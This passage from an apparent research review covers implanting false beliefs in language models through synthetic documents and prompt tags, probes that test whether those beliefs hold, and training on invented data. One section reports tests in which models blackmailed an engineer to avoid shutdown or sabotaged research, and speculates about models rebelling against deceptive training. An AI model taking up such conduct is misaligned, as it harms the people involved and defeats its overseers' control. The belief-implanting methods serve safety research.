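The model trained on a false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to an eighth, instead of a quarter as under the real inverse square law. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the false law and asked what was false, it picked out the law.

By the behavioural definition, this model believes the inverse cube law only in some situations. Belief in egregious claims was generally fragile in this way, especially when the researchers put the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked the model to reason about which was more likely.

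The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false claim before training. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model a choice between the true and false answers and recorded the probability of the false one. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most of the tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

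The likely reason is that the claims contradict different numbers of other facts. Few other facts depend on a vote in Kansas, so a few thousand documents can replace most of what the model knew about it. The inverse square law is connected to orbits, tides, satellites and much of textbook physics, and no set of documents covers all of that. When asked to criticize the law, the model probably draws on knowledge that the training left intact.

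This seems to conflict with the experiments on the Outlandish texts, where claims that contradicted common knowledge lasted longest. But those experiments measured whether a model could still produce a claim after further training. A model can remember a claim well and still identify it as false, as most people do with the claim that the Earth is flat.

### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors and labels a statement true or false. The researchers trained one on 200 statements about real things, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant, and then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted the probe as fooled only if it labelled the false claim true and the real fact false.

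With both SDF and prompting, this probe usually classified the false claims as true, except for the most egregious ones. The prompting result makes the probe a doubtful measure of belief, since prompted models often drop the claim as soon as someone questions it. The probe seems to detect what a model is treating as true at the moment, even when the model is only going along with a prompt.

So Slocum and colleagues built a more demanding test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 subjects that they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. If any single direction in the model's vectors separates truths from falsehoods in general, including implanted ones, this method has a good chance of finding it.

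The new probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For those eight, a linear classifier could not distinguish the model's internal representation of the false claim from that of a true one, though a more complex classifier might.

The probe's ability to detect implanted false facts does not prove that the model disbelieves them. The researchers also implanted true facts so that the probe could not merely recognize facts that came from synthetic documents, but the documents for the false facts used far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. When the researchers broke the probe down into recognizable features, one group of features responded to how normal or conventional something was, which may have come from this difference in wording. Another group responded to hypothetical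 scenarios. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims partly as hypothetical, but this falls well short of showing that it internally rejects them.

### One model for any false fact

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe whatever they put in a special tag in its prompt. Each training example had a false fact inside the tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They computed the loss only on the document. To test the model, they put a new fact in the tag and asked questions as usual.

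They also included some true facts, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. Without these, the model tended to assert false facts even when the tag was absent.

The main model was Qwen3-8B. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the model acted on the fact in 9% of its answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 10 percentage points.

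The same generator wrote the training facts and the test facts, which makes the test easier. Sutradhar and Roger also tested the model on false claims from two public data sets and counted only answers that didn't cite the prompt as their source. On this measure, belief rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to 0.6 with 4,000. For their own test facts, it rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The model learned something general, but some of what it learned was specific to the generator.

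#### How it compares with ordinary SDF

On causal consequences and rough estimates, the model came close to models trained on the individual facts with SDF. It did worse on practical tasks, where it often said that the fact came from its prompt. On every test, it did worse on facts dated after the cutoff. The model had no other knowledge of these events, which may be why it so often attributed them to the prompt.

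The difference was bigger when users challenged the model. In one test, a user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The original model asserted the false fact and maintained it through both objections in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after training. Ordinary SDF models still resisted the objections better.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. Resistance to the two objections rose to 55%, and the model cited the prompt less. But the reward covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, which the researchers acknowledge could simply teach a model not to mention where a fact came from.

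Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, give more reason for caution. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. Even the stricter count can be too high. Their judge accepted one answer as not citing the prompt even though its reasoning included the claim that Python was created in 2015 "as per the given account", which echoes the question's request for an answer "based on this account".

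#### Invented supporting detail

The models did more than use the fact in the tag. In published examples, they surrounded it with new inventions:

- Given that Tom Hanks had retired from acting to run a pottery business in Maine, a model named the business Hanks Pottery and placed it in the town of Waldoboro.
- Given that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, a model supplied a street address. To explain why Apple's own history mentions Cupertino, it made up a rebranding campaign in 2006.
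- Given an invented theorem that central banks must raise interest rates during deflation, a model reported that the Federal Reserve had done so in 1937 and that output then grew by 8.4%.

These details weren't in the prompt and don't follow from it. Like a density for orrenite, they add to the invention. The answers resemble the training documents, which were full of confident names, dates and figures, so the models probably learned that style along with the habit of accepting the tag.

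The Apple example also shows why it is odd to count resistance to challenge as a virtue in a belief. Cupertino is good evidence against the claim, but the model dismissed it by inventing another falsehood. Slocum and colleagues saw milder versions of this when they pointed out conflicts with known facts. Their models often answered vaguely that the matter was nuanced and kept the claim.

### Beliefs that stay local

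In other experiments, implanted claims spread much less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), a workshop paper, describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks.

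In the same study, training on conversations that stated liberal or conservative views had a wider effect. It influenced results on a task about gender bias, although its effect on political answers was weaker for questions further from the training topics. The researchers conclude that stated preferences affect a model's actions more readily than beliefs implanted through documents do.

These results are compatible with the smart oven case. The code for an oven needs a temperature, and the false claim supplies one. A fact about factory farming determines what a model should do only when combined with a view about how much animal suffering matters, and documents that only state facts may not change that view. The format of the training material could also matter. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large study of fine-tuning with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that knowledge generalized much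 better from questions and answers than from articles. But Slocum and colleagues got equally strong belief from invented conversations and from documents, as long as the model learned to predict the user's side of the conversation as well as the assistant's, so format alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Probes of two smaller Llama 3 models show that an implanted belief can spread unevenly to related statements. After training on the cake documents, the probability that a probe assigned to the false claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 0.09 to 0.47 in one with 8 billion. For neighbouring statements that the claim should have made more likely, the average probability rose by 0.27 in the smaller model and fell by 0.02 in the larger one. With another claim, that the results of arithmetic depend on location, both models moved in the expected direction.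 The averages are rough because each claim had only 20 neighbouring statements.

The same probes separated ordinary truths from falsehoods less clearly after training on any of three false claims. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap in probability between truths and falsehoods shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on correct mathematics also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so an unusual subject may be enough to cause the drop, whether or not false documents damage a model's general grasp of truth.

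### Is the model playing a part?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the model believes anything about cakes. On this view, the model has learned to continue text in which cakes bake at 450°F, and it stays in that role when someone asks it to program an oven, but it still has the right temperature stored somewhere.

A model can score well on simple questions about a false claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues instructed an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it did well on open questions and multiple choice. It did much worse when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning, whereas the SDF models mostly kept their answers.

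They also used situations where a false answer would cause real harm. Chat models are trained to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending should be more likely to stop. The pretending model returned to the truth much more often than the SDF models on subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This is good evidence of a difference, but not conclusive, because a model might also stay in a role when it shouldn't.

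In the most informative experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations that began with a statement that certain claims were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers, even for the most plausible claims. Merely labelling the documents as false had little effect except on egregious claims.

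Ordinary SDF seems to do more than teach models to play a part, because its effects persisted outside the part. Slocum and colleagues suggest that when a model pretends during training, the changes to its parameters affect the pretended role but not its normal answers. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't trace the changes inside the model. The same instruction to pretend was also less effective in documents than in conversations, so the boundary between role and belief depends partly on the format.

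#### What internal measurements can settle

Since a model's words can mislead, Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of doubt inside it. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the vectors in a model's middle layers into the words they make more likely. At each position, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

Just after reading a false fact in the tag, the original model had an average count of 0.53, compared with 0.01 for a true fact. An ordinary SDF model had a count of 0.01 for the claim it had been trained on and 0.32 for other false claims. The model trained to accept the tag had a count of 0.01 for both true and false facts.

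That looks like belief, but the models might instead have learned not to check what they read in the system prompt, which is different from judging it to be true. When the researchers put plainly false statements there without any tag, the original model's count of signs of doubt was 1.74, and the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. Training had therefore suppressed signs of doubt about false statements in the system prompt generally.

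The lens was also a poor predictor of which beliefs would last. Before reinforcement learning, the count of signs of doubt for a fact had almost no relation to whether the model kept asserting that fact under objections (a correlation of 0.03, where −1 would be a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up the facts with more signs of doubt.

Internal measurements are most useful when they show that a model treats an implanted claim differently from a truth, because that gives researchers a specific reason to look for situations in which the model would answer differently. For example, a probe might separate implanted claims from truths, or the lens might show words like "false" while the model asserts a claim. A measurement that finds no difference rules out only the kind of difference it can detect. The standard probe found no difference in prompted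 models that dropped their claims a moment later.

If belief is defined by behaviour, a sceptic who thinks the model is playing a role has to name a situation in which it would drop the role. For the false law of gravity, Slocum and colleagues found one by asking the model to criticize the law. For the most plausible claims, the only challenge that reliably worked was showing the model a detailed account of the truth. An equally detailed falsehood also swayed a model that had no role to play, so pretending explains little in those cases. The role-play objection is much stronger for the 27-billion-parameter model, which usually explained that it had taken the fact from its prompt.

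## Whether models keep fiction apart from fact

SDF documents present an invention as fact, and usually nothing else in the training data mentions it. But if the training data includes a novel about Hogwarts, it probably also includes encyclopedia entries, reviews and essays that call Hogwarts a fictional school. Models identify famous fiction of this kind almost perfectly, but they are less reliable with inventions that nobody else has written about.

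### The real-or-fictional test

To find out whether implanting one false fact damages a model's general sense of what exists, Sutradhar and Roger used a test devised by Peter Nutter and colleagues (2026). The test asks, for example, "Is orrenite real or fictional?" and supplies the first words of the answer, "It is". The researchers read off the probabilities of the next word and calculate

p = Pr(real) ÷ (Pr(real) + Pr(fictional))

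If the model gives "real" a probability of 6% and "fictional" 54%, p is 0.1. p is averaged over three wordings of the question, each asked once without a system prompt and once with each of two short system prompts. The model has to answer without reasoning in writing first.

One set of questions covers 24 famous fictional things, and another covers 24 newly invented ones. Each is paired with a real thing of a similar kind, so that a model can't tell which is real from the subject alone. Hogwarts is paired with Eton College, Darth Vader with the actor Alec Guinness, and orrenite with the real mineral olivine. The reality separation score is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the fictional ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell real things from fictional ones scores 0.

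The results are for Qwen3-8B. The SDF rows are averages over 25 copies of the model, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The "tag" rows are for the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept any fact they put in a tag.

| Fictional things | Model | p, real things | p, fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
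| Famous | Tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Newly invented | Tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

After SDF, the models separated real things from invented ones less well, almost entirely because they rated invented things as more likely to be real. They gave invented things like orrenite and the Ondari River, which had not appeared in their training, an average probability of about a third of being real. They still rated real things like olivine and the Irrawaddy as real.

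A general habit of answering "real" is an unlikely explanation, because the average for the real counterparts of famous fiction fell slightly. A better explanation is that each model had just been trained on thousands of documents that presented something made up as fact. Many of these were full of unfamiliar names, so the model learned not to treat an unfamiliar name as a reason for doubt. The tag model's false facts came after a tag in training, which may have limited the effect on questions without one.

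The average p for famous fiction also rose, about thirtyfold compared with about fortyfold for the new inventions, but it started so low that it remained small.

The test has a weakness, because a model's only evidence that orrenite is not a real mineral is the name's absence from its training data. The original model seems to label unfamiliar names as fictional, which works well when most of the real names are as well known as the Abel Prize. A fairer test would include real things that few texts mention, such as the mineral orientite. If the original model labeled those fictional too, its score of 0.938 would partly reflect how well known the real names in the test were.

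### Warnings on the documents

A person who reads "everything below is false" at the top of an article will usually not believe the article. Slocum and colleagues tried several such warnings on their training documents. The shortest said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another introduced the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

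The warnings reduced the models' belief only in the egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity. The models could still understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognized that the contents were false. The pattern was the same when the warnings appeared in invented conversations, whether in the user's question or the assistant's answer.

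Less explicit signs of invention didn't stop a model from accepting the claims either. The researchers showed the original Llama 3.3 70B model 40 of the training documents, without warnings, and asked how realistic they looked. On most subjects it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning. Yet after training on the documents, the same model treated the claims as true. It also rated the documents as more realistic than before, and for some of the most plausible claims it rated them above ordinary web pages.

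Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about SDF protects a model from it. Before implanting the false claims, they trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique. With another set, they implanted the claims first and then put the post in the prompt. Neither method reduced the models' belief in the claims.

They suggest two explanations. Models may not assess whether a document is realistic while they train on it, or the assessment may have little effect on what they learn. The training objective makes either plausible. A warning doesn't change which word comes next, so if the document gives 450°F for cakes, training still makes "450" more likely. A model could in principle learn to expect 450°F only after a warning, which would predict the documents just as well. But expecting it everywhere barely worsens the model's predictions, because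 few other texts in the training mixture give a baking temperature.

This would also explain why the egregious claims are different. So much of the model's knowledge conflicts with an inverse cube law that confining the law to documents with a warning may be the easier solution. This is a guess that the researchers didn't test.

### Learning which sources to trust

A warning might work better if a model had learned from earlier training what it means. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a model that kind of training in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, but replaced each name with a random string. For example, if "xyz" replaced Cleopatra, the answer to the question of what xyz did would be "queen".

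Other lines in the training data defined the strings. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The only difference between the tags was that definitions with the first were always right and those with the second were always wrong. For example, a definition with the second tag might define "abc" as Socrates when the answers about abc didn't fit Socrates.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, some with each tag, and included no questions about them. All the new definitions were correct, but when the researchers then asked about the strings, the model answered more accurately about those defined with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of those with the tag that had marked correct definitions in the first stage.

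The effect was small, but it was statistically significant over 20 repetitions with different strings and tags. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It was also stronger when the tag predicted more consistently whether a definition was right. The effect appeared only if the famous person's name came last, which fits the reversal failure.

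One result complicates the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable source. The researchers also tested a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers don't know why, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages of training. If the result holds, the model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag while accepting unknown sources by default. That would offer little protection against new inventions, which often come from sources the model hasn't seen.

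Slocum and colleagues later looked for a similar effect in SDF. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional but believable, or absent, but this made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so credibility may not have been the reason.

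A difference in training data could explain the two studies' different results. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study, tags marked exactly which definitions would help with the rest of the training data. In SDF, every document about cakes helps to predict every other one, whether it quotes a famous university or no source at all. This training gives the model no reason to discount any of the documents, so any distrust would have to come from pretraining, and Llama had apparently learned little distrust that applied to these documents. Both studies also used far less text than pretraining, which draws on sources of very different quality.

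### Novels in pretraining

Developers have long included novels in pretraining data. About a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's original LLaMA were fiction, according to an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, cited in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026). To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels.

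| Text with missing words | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| New novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

Training on novels greatly improved the model's performance on other novels and lowered its performance on Wikipedia by only 2 percentage points. Even that loss may not be due to fiction, since the mixed model was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text.

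Some words in the Wikipedia articles became easier to predict after training on novels. They included pronouns such as "you", "she" and "them", verbs such as "know" and "want", and words for possibilities such as "could" and "would". Predictions of names worsened most, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which the mixed model did worst by comparison. Roland and So suggest that the model learned from fiction to keep track of people through a text, because a pronoun refers to somebody already mentioned. This skill carries over from fiction to factual writing, so it is a modest example of grade 3.

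The researchers also had each model generate 50 sentences. About half of the mixed model's sentences included dialogue. The Wikipedia model wrote in an encyclopedic style, but much of its output can't have been true. One sentence described elections to the Lok Sabha in British India in 1902, about fifty years before that chamber first met. Leaving novels out of the training data doesn't stop a model from inventing things, and an invention is easier to mistake for fact when it's written like an encyclopedia entry.

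Roland and So measured how well BERT predicts words, not what it treats as true, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether novels make models confuse fiction with fact.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inventions in the prompt

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines how invented statements affect a model's answers about real things. The researchers used prompts instead of training, and tested 21 open-weight models on city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some invented statements came from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean. Others used newly made-up names, such as Norminsk being in Jamoates.

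The researchers put 100 such statements into a prompt and then asked the model whether a real statement, such as "Surat is in India", was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model called the real statement true without the invented statements in the prompt but not with them. The table shows the median share of true statements that models retracted.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
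|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |
| New inventions, spelled like real words | 51% | 49% |
| New inventions, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |

Fictional names often look odd, but spelling alone can't explain why new inventions caused more retractions than famous fiction, because the difference remained even when their letter patterns were similar. The difference was less clear for medical treatments.

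These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a retraction doesn't mean that a model has lost the fact. An answer of "neither true nor false" counts as a retraction, and it is fairly sensible after a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, because the question might be about another made-up world. Famous fiction is less confusing, since the model can connect Bikini Bottom to its source. The statements that models retracted also tended to be obscure or ambiguous. For example, "Lima is in the United States" is true of a city in Ohio, but most people would think of the one in Peru.

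Dies and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal vectors with the invented statements labelled as true. The more differently a model represents inventions and truths, the more this relabelling could change how a probe classifies real facts. In every subject, the relabelled probes rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements they had previously accepted. New inventions often caused at least as many of these rejections as famous fiction, but the differences were small and the order varied. The much larger effect found with prompts therefore reflects how models respond to a strange context more than what they have stored.

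### Stories about AI

A model can correctly identify a story as fiction and still learn from it how a certain kind of character behaves. This matters most when the character is an AI. In Anthropic's tests with fictional ethical dilemmas, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think Claude's safety training at the time had not covered such situations. On their account, the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI would. They suggest that these predictions came largely from science fiction.

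One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in it was not named Claude. To test the idea further, the researchers tried to change the expectations with more fiction. They had a model write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional, and the researchers did not aim them at blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

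After pretraining, one model was trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained only on the conversations. In a larger experiment, training on positive stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

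This is good evidence that invented documents can change how a model acts in situations the documents don't describe. It is weaker evidence about stories, because the fall to 19% came from a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution. The experiment with stories alone isolates their effect better, but comparing them with equally long stories about badly behaved AIs, or about no AI, would show whether the good behaviour in them mattered. The role of science fiction is still a hypothesis, and a direct test would require pretraining one model with science fiction and another without it.

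Sutradhar and Roger ran an experiment that bears on part of this explanation. If a model blackmails someone because it thinks it is in a story, telling it that the situation is real should change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to accept facts in a tag, then ran it through a version of the blackmail scenario. When the prompt didn't say whether the scenario was real, the model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. When the prompt said that this was a real company's email system, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 runs, depending on where the statement appeared. The statement had no clear effect on the original Qwen model either.

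Even without the statement, the trained model rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. Still, the result doesn't support the simplest version of the explanation, that the model misbehaves because it takes the whole scene for fiction. It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' main proposal, that fiction affects what a model expects an AI to do. A model could get those expectations from novels and still apply them in a situation it takes to be real.

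Stories about AI are also an unusual kind of invention, because training on them can make them come true. While training a model on text about orrenite doesn't bring orrenite into existence, a model trained on many stories about an AI refusing to blackmail people may itself refuse to do so.

### Could a model see through the stories?

Some researchers want to add such material during pretraining, when it might shape a model more deeply. The research group Geodesic has done this with about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, according to *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post that argues against the idea. Its author calls the argument speculative. It has three steps:

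1. Models are good at working out where a text came from, so a capable one should recognize the stories as fabricated, especially since nothing else in its training data refers to them.
2. Models learn differently from sources of different quality, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, so they may store fabricated documents differently from real ones.
3. A model that realizes its developers gave it a false picture of the world may come to act like a familiar character from fiction, the child who discovers that its parents lied and rebels against them.

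The first step is plausible, since Llama already rated most of Slocum and colleagues' documents as highly synthetic. The second is doubtful, because Llama learned the claims anyway. The author replies that Slocum and colleagues used only about 20 million tokens of synthetic documents, and that larger models, with a more consistent picture of the world, might represent such documents differently. Both points are fair reasons to run the experiment at a larger scale, but neither is evidence of how it would turn out.

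Nobody in the discussion offers evidence for the third step, and the author agrees that the evidence is weak. One commenter points out that a model would have to understand its situation during pretraining, or remember the documents in detail later. Even then, it would have no obvious reason to resent these stories in particular, because it would also have read synthetic text made for many other purposes. The author answers that documents about how AIs behave are meant to change what a model believes about the world, whereas practice problems and written-out reasoning are not.

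That answer applies much better to invented news reports about well-behaved AIs than to openly fictional stories like those Kutasov and colleagues used, because a model that recognizes such a story as fiction hasn't discovered a deception. Another reply proposes telling models directly that the documents are synthetic and what they are for, which the post's author supports. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this would hardly weaken what models learn from the documents, because their warnings had little effect except on egregious claims. But they tested false facts, not examples of good behaviour, and an instruction to pretend did stop models from learning false facts in conversations. Developers would therefore need to check that a model told it is reading fiction still takes on the behaviour in the stories, rather than only learning to play the part when asked.

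## Training on invented worlds and rule-made data: what skills carry over

Several experiments from 2026 tested for grade 3 newness, meaning that a skill learned from invented material works on real problems. They used invented families, altered documents and strings of brackets.

### Invented families and real questions

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained models on questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The people came from PhantomWiki, a program that generates small fictional worlds and an encyclopedia-style article about each inhabitant. The researchers made 34 worlds of 25 people and used 31 of them for training. Each prompt contained all 25 articles from one world, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

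The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The program that generates a world also produces the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the model's answers by hand. The researchers trained other copies of the models on made-up arithmetic problems, family trees, and puzzles about who is lying, with 10,000 questions of each kind.

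They then tested the models on five sets of multi-step questions, mostly based on Wikipedia. The prompts contained the paragraphs needed for the answer along with irrelevant ones. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with some credit for partly correct answers.

All four kinds of invented data improved the results. Training on PhantomWiki raised the scores of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters by between 56% and 131%. These percentages are large partly because the model started low, at 0.14 to 0.37 on three of the five tests. Training on arithmetic problems raised its score on one of them, HotpotQA, from 0.36 to 0.48.

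A model could also gain points by learning to put its answer in the required format. When the researchers rewarded only the format, a Qwen2.5 model's HotpotQA score rose from 0.02 to 0.43, but the small Qwen3 model's score rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of the improvement in the Qwen3 models came from learning to combine facts. That conclusion is too strong for the 1.7-billion-parameter version, whose score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with the format reward alone and to 0.67 with training on arithmetic problems.

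Imitating worked solutions was much less effective. It raised the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on the invented arithmetic problems from 2% to 77%, but raised its HotpotQA score only from 0.36 to 0.40. The larger model's HotpotQA score fell slightly.

The researchers raise another possible explanation. The models had probably read Wikipedia in pretraining, so they might have become better at combining facts they had already memorized. To check this, the researchers tested the models on invented worlds not used in training. The models improved there too, including on questions with more steps than any they had trained on.

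This result shows that the models learned something that doesn't depend on memorized facts, but not how much memory contributed to the Wikipedia scores. CofCA, one of the five tests, provides better evidence because its Wikipedia-based questions were rewritten so that remembered facts wouldn't help. Scores rose on that test too, and the models' written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers.

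So the models learned a skill from material about invented people that works on real questions. Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better, though those questions are expensive to write. The experiment doesn't address the earlier failures to combine facts from memory, because the prompt supplied the facts here.

### Real documents with the facts changed

Instead of inventing a world, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, altered real documents such as court opinions, game manuals and technical standards. Their method has four steps:

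1. A language model rewrites a document with different names and numbers, and changes the order of its lists and the numbering of its sections.
2. The model writes questions about the new version, each with at least seven criteria for a good answer.
3. A larger "teacher" model answers each question with and without the document. The researchers keep the question only if the answer meets at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the difference is at least 40 percentage points.
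4. A smaller "student" model trains on the teacher's reasoning and answers.

Rewriting a document means the teacher model has to use the text instead of answering from memory. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored nearly zero when the researchers rewrote the standard and again withheld the text.

The finished data set had 9,625 questions about 3,515 documents. The student was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The test was CL-bench, whose 1,899 tasks require a model to learn rules, facts or procedures from a long document in the prompt. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

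| CL-bench tasks | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.7% | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| Fictional contexts | 17.5% | 31.1% | 32.9% |
| Public documents | 9.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |

The labels come from the researchers' own rough audit. The fictional group includes a few unclear cases, and some of the public documents had been modified. The researchers also note that the public-document tasks may be harder.

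The most striking gain, from 17.5% to 31.1%, is on fictional contexts, so it mostly shows that a skill learned on one set of invented material carries over to another. The row for public documents is better evidence of grade 3, but the gain there is much smaller.

Some of the improvement may come from imitating a teacher with 2.4 trillion parameters. But reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher to imitate, still raised the overall score from 13.7% to 16.9%. The best of the three teachers tested produced the weakest student, so a stronger teacher didn't always help.

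Wu and colleagues also found that documents written from scratch by language models were too simple and too similar to one another, and that training on them helped little. The altered documents therefore probably get much of their value from the real documents they are based on. A rewritten court opinion, for example, has false names and dates but keeps the structure of the judge's argument.

### Strings of brackets

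Rule-made data doesn't borrow anything from real documents. Here is a string from an artificial language with two kinds of bracket:

( [ ] [ ] )

The grammar requires every opening bracket to have a closing partner, which may come hundreds of symbols later. After ( [, for example, both brackets are open. If the next symbol closes a bracket, it has to be the square one, because that was opened last. To predict the string, a model therefore has to keep track of which brackets are open and in what order. Many of the experiments use a "shuffled" version in which different kinds of bracket can cross, as in ( [ ) ], so the model only needs to know which kinds are open.

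In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on rule-made data before ordinary pretraining. Besides brackets, their tasks included copying, reversing and sorting sequences, removing duplicates, and predicting the next state of a cellular automaton.

The researchers first tried this on tiny two-layer models. The models had to retrieve one value from a list of 30 labelled values, and a warm-up on brackets raised their accuracy from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols in the warm-up data kept their frequencies but destroyed the structure, and the best warm-up for each task then no longer helped.

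With larger models, as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of additional rule-made data improved ordinary pretraining. The researchers also measured how much ordinary data a warmed-up model needed to match one trained on all of it:

| Ordinary training data | Size | Rule-made tokens | Share of ordinary data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code with comments | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
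| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

The improvement extended to practical tasks. A 124-million-parameter model with a warm-up solved some short programming problems, while the same model without one solved none in up to 80 attempts.

Jiang and colleagues kept some of the warmed-up layers and reset the rest to random values to find which ones produced the benefit. Attention layers carry information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. The attention layers mattered most for pure code, the feed-forward layers mattered most for natural language, and both helped with data that mixed code and natural language. The natural language result is surprising because researchers usually associate feed-forward layers with stored facts, and the warm-up data contained no facts.

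### Cellular automata with random rules

For *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues generated sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten colours. A small neural network with random parameters sets each cell's next colour from the cell and its eight neighbours. This rule is new for every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, since these were too regular.

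They warmed up models on 164 million tokens of this data, then trained them on ordinary text. Models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity than models without a warm-up, and reached those models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a 5% reduction means the loss is about 0.05 lower. Warming up on automata data even worked better than warming up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

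The effect on reasoning was less consistent. With 32 attempts per question, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

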